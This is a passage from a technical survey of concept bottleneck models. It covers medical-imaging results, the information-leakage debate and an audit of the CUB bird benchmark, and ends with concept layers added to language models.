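|---|---|
| Concept model, independent | 0.435 |
| Concept model, sequential | 0.418 |
| Concept model, joint | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 |
| Network that predicts findings and grade separately | 0.425 |

Restricting the network to ten findings did not reduce accuracy, whereas restricting the HIGGS network to seven masses did. The small improvement over the ordinary network probably came mostly from the extra labels, because a network that learned to predict the findings alongside the grade, without having to base the grade on them, achieved about 70% of that improvement.

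The sequential model also needed less data, matching the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training examples. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for linear models in which the answer depends on d inputs only through k concepts. With many training examples, the avoidable error of an independent concept model, divided by that of a model that predicts directly from the inputs, is at most

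[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth as large as the answer's, the bound is 0.1. If both are equally noisy, it is about 0.5. As in Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, reducing the number of dimensions helps when the encoder keeps what the task needs.

Knee grading suits this method especially well because the scale defines each grade by the findings. The way the study collected its labels may also have helped. Radiologists scored bone spurs and sclerosis only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs may therefore mean that nobody checked for them, like the heart rates of zero in the pneumonia data. Everyone who received these automatic zeros had the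 lowest merged grade in both knees, so the zeros partly encode the grade that the model has to predict.

Koh and colleagues then tested interventions by replacing the detector's scores with the recorded findings, starting with the finding whose correction had helped most on separate data. Two replacements reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, because its f had learned from radiologists' findings. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate after the replacements, which suggests that its scores no longer measured the findings they were named after.

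Software supplied these corrections, and most of the recorded findings came from a single radiologist. The experiment does not show how often a doctor would notice a wrong score, or whether a doctor who had checked the findings would still benefit from the model's grade.

### Medical images in 2025 and 2026

*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) used 8,260 knee X-rays covering all five grades. Its software measures the joint space and scores bone spurs and sclerosis, producing 50 numbers. Boosted trees that received only these numbers had an AUC of 0.805 and a weighted kappa of 0.629. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the recorded grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. A network that received both the numbers and the image had an AUC of 0.902 and a kappa of 0.844. *Knee-xRAI* cites a kappa of up to 0.83 for earlier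 networks that grade directly from images.

Weak detectors probably explain much of the shortfall. Orthopaedic specialists marked findings on only 400 to 500 images. The bone-spur detector's average kappa was 0.38 across four sites and only 0.10 at the worst one, and the sclerosis detector's AUC was 0.61. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (2019) reported kappas of 0.79 to 0.94 for spurs and narrowing on another set of X-rays, so better detectors are possible. In Irfan and colleagues' model, the joint-space measurements alone gave a kappa of 0.610, so the other findings added very little. Many of the numbers describing sclerosis are texture statistics that few doctors would recognise.

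Recent results from breast ultrasound depend heavily on the images used. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, trained models to predict six standard descriptors of a breast lesion, such as its margin and orientation, and then whether the lesion is malignant. Before any corrections, AUCs for malignancy ranged from 0.714 to 0.975 across three image collections and two training methods. The models predicted the descriptors poorly, so the better diagnoses probably relied on something else. This was possible because the models represent each descriptor with a list of numbers rather than one score, which leaves room for other information to leak through.

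*TRACE* (2026) cites an earlier breast ultrasound study in which clinicians' corrections improved classification. To study when corrections help, Lai and colleagues separate their effects:

average loss after correction = average loss before + harm − useful gain.

Harm counts the corrections that increase the loss, and useful gain counts those that reduce it. A model that ignores all corrections scores zero on both. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) proposes a training penalty for cases where correcting one more concept raises the loss.

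However, corrections that do less harm do not always produce better predictions. Lai and colleagues compared training on the average loss across possible corrections with training on the worst loss. Both methods started from the same uncorrected predictions. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more, so its corrected predictions were worse than those from average-loss training.

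### Avoiding the cost of concept labels

Koh and colleagues used ten scores for each of 36,369 observations, or more than 360,000 labels, though they set many of them to zero. Lai and colleagues had a radiologist and a sonographer mark every ultrasound image independently, and a reader with 16 years of experience settled their disagreements. Few hospitals could do this much labeling for every new task.

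*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reduces the work by labeling only some of the images. Two radiologists examined heat maps for its concepts and agreed that the maps highlighted the intended regions. This is limited evidence that the concepts are right, because several findings can occur in the same region.

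In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network that summarises each image as a vector. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, possibly from a different dataset, and find the boundary that best separates the two groups of vectors. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept, and an image's score for the concept is how far its vector extends in that direction. A weighted sum of the scores gives the answer.

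Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on skin lesions with eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as a blue-whitish veil. On the HAM10000 collection, the AUC for detecting malignant lesions was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On ISIC, it was 0.736, compared with 0.821. They describe the method as matching the original network on both, but the difference on ISIC is substantial.

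In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed the need for concept labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, for things commonly seen around it, and for the broader categories it belongs to. They deleted long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to a class name, since "lemon" would not explain why a model answered "lemon". They then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each remaining phrase fitted each training image. They trained a layer on top of an existing network to imitate those scores and discarded the phrases the layer could not learn. A final layer predicts each class from only 25 to 35 of the remaining concepts.

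On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, their model used 4,505 concepts and classified 71.95% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network. An ordinary network with a similarly sparse final layer scored 74.35%, so a little under half of the drop in accuracy came from the sparse final layer and the rest from using concepts.

Recent concept models still score lower than ordinary ones. A 2026 model by Shi, Yan and colleagues, in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, averages 3.94 percentage points below CLIP on image classification after training on each dataset. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.47% for a concept model and 91.30% for an ordinary classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, both using an older image network. On photographs of places, with the same older network, the scores were 35.44% and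 47.33%. With a newer network, the ImageNet scores were 96.14% and 96.56%, so a better image network can almost close the gap.

But accuracy may say nothing about the concepts. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept list with random strings of letters, a model with Oikarinen and colleagues' linear design still classified over 85% of the 100-class images correctly. That design multiplies an image's vector v by a matrix A to get concept scores, then multiplies the scores by a matrix B to get class scores. The result is

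B(Av) = (BA)v,

which is the same as a single multiplication. If the list is long enough, B can undo the concept step and reproduce an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in the image vector. They then added a nonlinear step to the concept detector, which prevents the two multiplications from merging. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

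Medical concepts are harder to score automatically. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as a blue-whitish veil. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* instead uses BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million biomedical images and captions, to score 62 concepts in colonoscopy images. Doctors do not have to mark each image, but the detector is trained on BiomedCLIP's scores, including the wrong ones.

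### When the list of findings is incomplete

Even perfect detectors cannot make up for a missing concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses completeness as

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

which means that once the findings C are known, the image X provides almost no further information about the answer Y. Bone deformity helps define severe arthritis but is not among Koh and colleagues' ten findings. Suppose two knees have identical scores on all ten, but one is deformed and has grade 4 while the other has grade 3. The predictor has to give both the same grade. Its best single prediction is 3.5, which is half a grade wrong for each knee.

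Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are normal, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A common response is to add a side channel that passes a learned representation of the image directly to the final predictor, bypassing the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted their concept model, then trained a second model on the network's full vector to correct the concept model's errors. The AUC rose from 0.947 to 0.962 on HAM10000 and from 0.736 to 0.801 on ISIC. The second model recovered nearly all of the AUC lost relative to the original network on HAM10000 and about three-quarters on ISIC, although the ISIC result varied considerably between runs.

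With a side channel, the named findings explain only part of the prediction, and correcting them may have less effect. If a radiologist lowers the narrowing score from 2 to 1, the side channel can still respond to the narrow gap in the image. Koh and colleagues identify this as a drawback.

Irfan and colleagues tested how much their network, which also had access to the image, relied on its 50 measurements. They set all the measurements to zero, which meant an average value because the measurements were standardised. The network's kappa fell from 0.844 to about 0.746, still well above the 0.629 that boosted trees achieved with the measurements alone, so the image evidently carried much of the information needed for grading. But the measurements could also override the image. When they set only the joint-space measurements to zero, the share of grade 4 knees that the network recognised fell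 from 88% to 0%.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training can keep corrections effective by penalising the errors a model makes after all its concepts are set to their true values. Tests on bird photographs support this, even for models with large side channels. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict bottleneck has no advantage as an explanation, because it too is only partial. This is less convincing, because the radiologist can see every score that went into a strict bottleneck's grade, even though the grade may be wrong. A side channel could learn an error like the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, and the named findings would not reveal it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate but regards it as a general problem of neural networks. However, finding such errors is one of the main reasons to use named features.

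Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed a side channel that changes when someone corrects a concept. Their model estimates how the concepts and the side channel's values vary together. With one concept and one side-channel value, a correction of size Δ changes the side-channel value by

(covariance of the two / variance of the concept) · Δ.

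If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, lowering the concept's value by 1 lowers the side-channel value by 0.5. Marcou and colleagues report that when the list of concepts is incomplete, their model improves accuracy and corrections remain effective, but they tested it on photographs of birds and other animals, not on medical images. The side channel's values also have no names, so a radiologist could see that a correction had changed them but not what the change meant.

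## Whether named features of birds carry what their names say

The standard image benchmark for concept bottleneck models is a set of bird photographs. It suits tests of named features because it also includes species names, a list of visible features and the position of each body part. Researchers have used it to show that concept models are accurate, and also that a score named "wing pattern" may depend very little on the wing.

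### The CUB benchmark

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has labels for 312 attributes, such as a yellow wing or a hooked bill. One worker per photograph, on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, marked each attribute as present or absent and rated each answer from 1 (attribute hidden from view) to 4 (definite). The data also include the positions of 15 body parts.

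Individual workers make mistakes, so Koh and colleagues combined the workers' answers before training their bird models. If an attribute was marked in most photographs of a species, they assigned it to every photograph of that species, and otherwise to none. They then dropped attributes that too few species had, leaving 112 concepts. Most later studies use this version of the labels.

Voting cancels many individual errors, but it also gives every bird of a species the same labels. A bird photographed from the front has the same tail labels as one photographed from behind, and a dull female has the same colour labels as a bright male. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the shared labels also allow a shortcut. A network that recognises the species can output that species' labels and score 100% on the concepts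 without detecting a beak or a wing.

### Two kinds of leakage

Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the detector's score for it, and Y the species. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes leakage between concepts, where

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j),

from leakage of the task into a concept, where

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

In the first case, the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true label would, and in the second, it carries more information about the species than the true label would. Only the excess counts as leakage. If most birds with hooked bills also have large bodies, the true label for "hooked bill" and a perfect score for it will both carry some information about size, so that information is not leakage.

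Suppose two equally common species both have curved beaks, and a detector scores "curved beak" at about 0.93 for the first and 0.87 for the second. The true label is "yes" for both, so it gives no information about which species is in the photograph. A predictor can still get a full bit of information from the score by answering "first species" above 0.90 and "second species" below it. A person reading the scores learns only that both beaks are almost certainly curved. If that person confirms the second bird's curved beak by setting its score to 1, the predictor wrongly switches to the first species.

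The difference between 0.93 and 0.87 might arise because the first species has a more strongly curved beak, in which case the name would still describe the score fairly well. It might also come from the colour of the head, and the inequalities do not distinguish these cases. They also fail to detect the lookup shortcut. A network that recognises the species and reports its official labels exactly has no leakage by either definition, even though none of its scores depends on the feature it is named after.

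### How researchers found the problem

The first clear sign that a feature's score can contain more than the named finding came from the knee X-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models that used only one of the ten findings at a time. A single finding should predict the grade poorly, and when the predictor received the radiologists' value for one finding, its error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades. Jointly trained models limited to a single score had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. For one finding, the error was 0.44 with the model's score and 0.80 with the radiologists' value, so the score must have contained other information about the grade.

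Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training, in which the grade influences the detectors, and suggested that independent training may be the only way to avoid it. The problem may be wider, because in their results for sequential training, where the grade does not influence the detectors, the error was still lower than with the true value for nine of the ten findings, though by no more than 0.09.

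Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explained how leakage can occur without joint training. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five". The right answer was always "no", so the true labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores did so with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", which varies by digit. The two scores roughly followed the main direction along which the images vary, and that direction alone was enough for 86% accuracy.

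Leakage grew worse when the list of concepts was incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, with named concepts for only the first two. If those two have opposite signs, the third decides the answer, so a network given their true labels reached an AUC of only 0.875. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, and each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed slot did not solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably represent the missing concept and the named scores still contained information about one another.

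This makes the final predictor's weights hard to interpret. If a score for "increased tremors" helps a model diagnose Parkinson's disease, a reader may conclude that tremors predict the disease in the data, but the model may be using other information in the score. Rounding each score to yes or no helps less than one might expect. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about simple images. The linear model that Tapli and colleagues tested with random strings was also about as accurate when its concepts were words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law.

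Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to check which parts of a bird photograph influenced each score. In these maps, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg color" did not depend on the leg, even with independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) describes models that predict a feature of a bird part without needing the part to be visible. One cause appears to be the choice of labels. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), chest X-ray models trained on labels shared by a whole class produced nearly the same heat map for every concept, while models trained on labels for each image produced distinct maps.

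But heat maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing methods for making them may be unsuitable for concept models. Stronger tests change the photograph or limit how much of it a detector can use.

### An audit of the bird models

Saralajew and colleagues ran such tests in October 2026, starting with a comparison of the two sets of CUB labels. The shared species labels agreed with the workers' labels for individual photographs on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers called definite raised this to about 84%, so uncertain answers do not explain the mismatch. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that the species label marks as absent, often because only a minority of photographs of that species show it.

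Concept models trained on the species labels match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector can get well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows. This limit is probably too strict, because some disagreements are workers' errors that the vote corrected, and a careful detector would not repeat them. But other evidence also suggests that the models recognise species. When the team rounded one model's scores to yes or no, the results differed from the nearest species' official list on an average of only 4 of the 112 concepts.

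Concept accuracy cannot show whether a feature carries what its name says, even when researchers measure accuracy on the workers' labels. A bottleneck model trained on species labels matched 81.1% of the workers' labels, while one trained on the workers' labels matched 80.0%. A model can therefore predict the workers' labels about as well by learning what each species usually looks like as by training on those labels.

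The team then estimated how well the concepts identify the species when they describe the individual photograph. They gave three kinds of classifier the workers' labels for the 112 concepts, without the image. The best classifier identified the species in 37.5% of photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Reported accuracies for concept models are commonly over 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a network can use how curved a beak is while the label records only yes or no, and the workers' errors also lower the 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than an upper limit.

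The extra information can bypass the concept scores or be contained in them. To distinguish these cases, the team trained a simple classifier to predict the species from a finished model's concept scores alone. They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers and computes the displayed score from that list.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores |
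|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The embedding model's predictions clearly use information that its displayed scores lack, especially when it learned from the photograph labels. In that case, a classifier given its internal lists reached 68.6%, about the same as the model itself. The ordinary bottleneck model's scores contain nearly all of the information its predictions use. Rounding the scores removes almost none of that information in models trained on species labels, because 112 yes-or-no answers together can identify one of 200 species.

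### Limiting what a detector can see

To find out how species information gets into the concept scores, the team built detectors that compute each score from one small patch of the photograph, whereas an ordinary network can use most or all of the image. The detector scores every patch for a concept and keeps the highest score. Each photograph was 224 by 224 pixels, cropped around the bird. The team trained the detectors using only the concept labels, then used a simple classifier to predict the species from the scores.

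| Area behind each score | Concept labels correct | Species correct, from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the detectors from the full image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 percentage points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Most of the species information in ordinary concept scores therefore seems to come from outside any small patch. Training the 33-pixel detectors on the species as well raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Training on the species task changed what the concept scores measured, as Margeloiu and colleagues had argued.

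Some of the 29 points may have been legitimate, because wing shape and plumage pattern, which a person would use, may not fit into a 33-pixel patch. The patch network may also differ from the ordinary one in other ways, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. They note that 43% is close to the 37% that the true labels support, but the 43% comes from detectors trained on species labels, while the 37% comes from photograph labels. Patch detectors trained on photograph labels supported only 25%.

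Another route for species information is the length of the vector that represents the image. A standard concept score is

s_i = w_i · g = |w_i| |g| cos θ_i,

where g is the image's vector, w_i is the concept's vector and θ_i is the angle between them. A longer g makes many scores more extreme at once, whether or not it points towards the concepts. In a separate test on a weaker model, the team fixed all the lengths at 1 so that only the angles mattered. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

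### Finding and hiding the evidence

Patch detectors let researchers trace a score to the exact place it came from. Saralajew and colleagues compared that place with the marked body parts and counted a match if it was within about 34 pixels of the correct part. A point chosen at random would match roughly 7% of the time.

| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on photograph labels |
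|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Detectors trained on species labels responded mostly to the head, even for concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is a good predictor of the species, and every photograph of a species has the same wing labels, so the head also predicts the wing labels well. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced this problem considerably, but the detectors still did no better than chance on tails and legs. The test includes only concepts that the detector correctly marked as present, so it does not show where mistaken scores come from.

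A different test, which works on any model, is to blur the relevant part and see whether the score falls. Blurring it lowered the patch detectors' scores by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. The embedding model's scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet the same blurring changed that model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a person watching the scores would have seen almost no change in them when the prediction changed.

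The patch detectors passed this test mainly because of the head concepts. Blurring the relevant part lowered their scores by 0.755 for head concepts but only 0.135 for the others. Saralajew and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on label-free concept models, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced. In that experiment, scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

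The patch, localisation and blurring tests have different weaknesses but give consistent results, so together they are good evidence that many scores on this benchmark depend on something other than the named part. No single result is decisive, partly because blurring can create images unlike any in the training data. The audit covers only CUB, where images of the same species share labels, which makes the problem more likely. The knee X-rays are labelled individually, so models trained on them have no shared species labels to learn, though Margeloiu and colleagues found task leakage there too.

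### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga had defended leakage in June 2026, a few months before the audit. When the list of concepts is incomplete, leakage can supply the information that an accurate model still needs. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the representation, R, supplies what the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

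Localisation means that a concept's information about the species is only in the part that a correction changes. Correcting "curved beak" then replaces the information about the beak and leaves the rest unchanged.

Sufficiency is easier to train for than localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint loss:

total loss = task loss + λ₁ · concept loss + λ₂ · (task loss after every concept is set to its true value).

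Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising the last term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. The hypothesis is that localisation should follow, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using the corrected values where they already are is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

To test the approach, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of CUB's concept groups, which left 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck model identified 47.6% of species, while a model with a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the new term, identified 73.3%. Both recognised the named concepts equally well, with average AUCs of about 0.94, but corrections helped the second model more. Without the new term, corrections had almost no effect on some of the leaky models.

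Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used the concepts. For each species, the models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Two strict models trained from different starting values shared 4.5, while the strict model and a leaky model trained without the new term shared only 2.0. The pattern was similar when more or fewer top inputs were compared. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too, and that claims to the contrary cannot be tested unless their proponents define interpretability.

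These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are less convincing about whether the scores measure the features they are named after. Similar weights on "curved beak" show that both models rely on that score to a similar degree, but don't show that it measures a beak. The comparison also ranks inputs one at a time, while the 500 unnamed numbers may have a large combined effect. These numbers must affect many predictions, since accuracy rose by 26 points. Blurring the beak and checking whether the score changes would test what the score measures, but Espinosa Zarlenga did not do this.

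The corrections in these experiments also came from the shared species labels. A birdwatcher correcting the model would report what the photograph shows, which differs from the species label about 18% of the time if the workers are a fair guide. The simulated corrections may therefore supply information about the species that nobody could get from the picture. CUB's 112 concepts are complete with species labels, because each species has its own profile and can be fully identified from it, but they support only about 37% accuracy with photograph labels.

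Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but they want researchers to find out where a model's extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what named features are for. Espinosa Zarlenga's results are encouraging for users who only want to supply hints to an accurate model, but the audit's results matter more for those who want to learn from the scores why the model gave its answer.

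### When correcting a few concepts makes things worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored, qualifies the earlier argument. It proves that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, while correct interventions still do great harm.

The proof uses a construction like the two-coin example. Suppose the answer is the sum of 1 for a curved beak and 10 for a crest, and only the beak has a named score. The side channel stores whether the crest matches the beak score, and the predictor works out the crest by comparing the two. Now suppose a bird has both features, so the true answer is 11, but the detector wrongly gives the beak a score of 0. The side channel stores "different" because the crest is present and the beak score is 0. The predictor infers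 a crest and answers 10, which is off by 1. If a person corrects the beak score to 1, the side channel still contains "different", so the predictor infers no crest and answers 1, which is off by 10.

This solution shows that the two conditions guarantee nothing about corrections, but it doesn't show that trained models behave this way. The added loss term would also discourage this solution, because its error is large after the correction. The objection to the training method comes from the experiments. The loss term measures error only when every concept is correct, while people usually correct only a few.

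The paper tests this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, using labels for individual photographs, and simulates 512 random orders of correction for each model. Without the added term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the term, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one stage where the loss was higher than with no corrections. At the worst stage, the increase averaged 0.0054, almost three times the gain from correcting all 50.

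The proposed remedy adds the average of

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

over randomly chosen sets of corrected concepts. This term adjusts the side channel and the final predictor but not the concept detectors, so the model can't reduce the penalty by changing what it predicts for the concepts. With both terms, the worst increase averaged 0.0004, and 51.4% of orders still included a harmful stage. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% in all versions. Most of the harm therefore disappears at little cost, but a user who corrects a few concepts still has no guarantee of a better answer. Harm was also more common when the named concepts left more of the species unexplained, which is the situation in which Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary. The simulated users chose concepts at random, whereas real ones would probably start with the features they could see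 best or thought most important.

### Limiting the information in the scores

Other researchers try to reduce leakage directly. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest training concept scores to share as little information with one another as possible, but only when the concepts really are independent, which features of birds often are not. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead limit how much the scores reveal about the photograph. One version of their training loss is, in essence,

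concept loss + task loss + β · I(X; Ĉ),

where β sets the price of each unit of information about the image X. The idea is that a detector will keep what it needs for the concepts and the species and discard the rest.

On CUB, the penalty raised species accuracy by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points for all seven types of concept model that Galliamov and colleagues tried. An ordinary jointly trained model improved from 70.8% to about 72.7%, while a network without concepts reached 91.9%. A measure of how much information individual scores contain about other concepts fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. Accuracy also rose steadily as the team corrected more groups of concepts, whereas the same model's accuracy fell partway through without the penalty.

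Missing concepts still affect leakage much more than the penalty does. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the leakage measure for the ordinary model rose from 4.69 to 16.29, and the penalty reduced it only to about 13.2.

It is also unclear why the method works. The team expected the penalty to reduce the information that scores contain about the image, but in some cases the scores of ordinary concept models contained less of it than those of the penalised models. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful details too readily. They tried six values of β without a conclusive result and settled on 0.5. The penalised models also differ slightly from the originals in design, which may account for some of the improvement.

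Even a penalty that worked as intended might not remove the leakage that matters most on CUB. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in a photograph. A model could discard nearly everything else about the picture and still encode the species in its scores, and the task loss rewards it for doing so. If a detector recognised the species and reproduced its official labels, the leakage measures would not reveal it, because they use those same labels for comparison. Galliamov and colleagues did not blur any beaks or wings to see whether the scores changed.

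## Language models with built-in concepts, and features found after training

A language model's input consists of words, but this doesn't give the model named features, because the first step replaces the words with numbers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of learned numbers. The vector has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. A page of 500 tokens becomes more than a million numbers in Gemma-2-2B, and no person has defined what any of them means.

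Gemma-2-2B then passes the vectors through 26 layers, which mix information from the surrounding text into each vector. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" may reflect whether the text is about rivers or loans. People can't read this off the individual numbers, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a common explanation called the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its vectors have numbers. Each feature has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, and the directions overlap.

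Engineers can add a layer of named concepts before training, as in a concept bottleneck model, or search a trained model for directions and name the ones they find.

### A concept layer for classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added concept layers to existing language models. To sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and obtained 248, such as "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes". Next they needed a score for every concept in every review. Asking a language model each time would have taken about 267 million queries for their largest task, so they used a small embedding model instead. The score of concept c for text x is

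s(c, x) = E(c) · E(x),

where E gives a text's embedding vector and the product is larger when the two vectors point the same way. Scoring took 1.6 hours on each of the largest datasets.

These scores contain mistakes, so Sun and colleagues corrected them using each review's correct class. ChatGPT had proposed each concept for a particular class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero if the review belongs to a different class or if the score is negative. They then trained the language model and a concept layer, with one neuron per concept, to reproduce the corrected scores. A weighted sum of the neurons' outputs predicts the class, and training keeps most of the weights at zero.

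| Test accuracy | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concept model, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction removes almost all of the accuracy gap but weakens the link between a concept and its name. One negative review in the paper praises the lobster tails and complains about the price. In training, the correction would set "amazing flavors" to zero for such a review, even though the reviewer liked the food. As with the shared species labels for birds, a layer could match much of its target by recognising the class.

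Sun and colleagues asked online workers whether the texts that most strongly activated a neuron fitted its concept. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier kind of concept model, which the researchers had trained on only 1,000 texts per dataset. The workers saw only texts that strongly activated the neuron, so the test could not detect texts that mentioned the concept but activated the neuron weakly.

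In another test, the team deleted the "overpriced" neuron from the Yelp model, and 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as describing high prices. The neuron's name is therefore mostly right, but in about a fifth of the reviews it may have been responding to something else.

### A concept layer for writing text

A few hundred concepts may be enough to classify reviews, but not to choose every next word. For text generation, Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed neurons beside the concept layer in Llama-3-8B. The final layer uses both to score each token in the vocabulary. The concepts in this experiment were the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news.

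The unnamed neurons are a side channel like those in the image models, so the final layer could rely on them instead of the concepts. To discourage this, the team trained a temporary classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons so that the classifier's predictions would favour no concept. They then tried to steer the model by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and used another classifier to check whether the resulting text belonged to the chosen class.

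| Result | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success without the temporary classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity, concept model | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, ordinary model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

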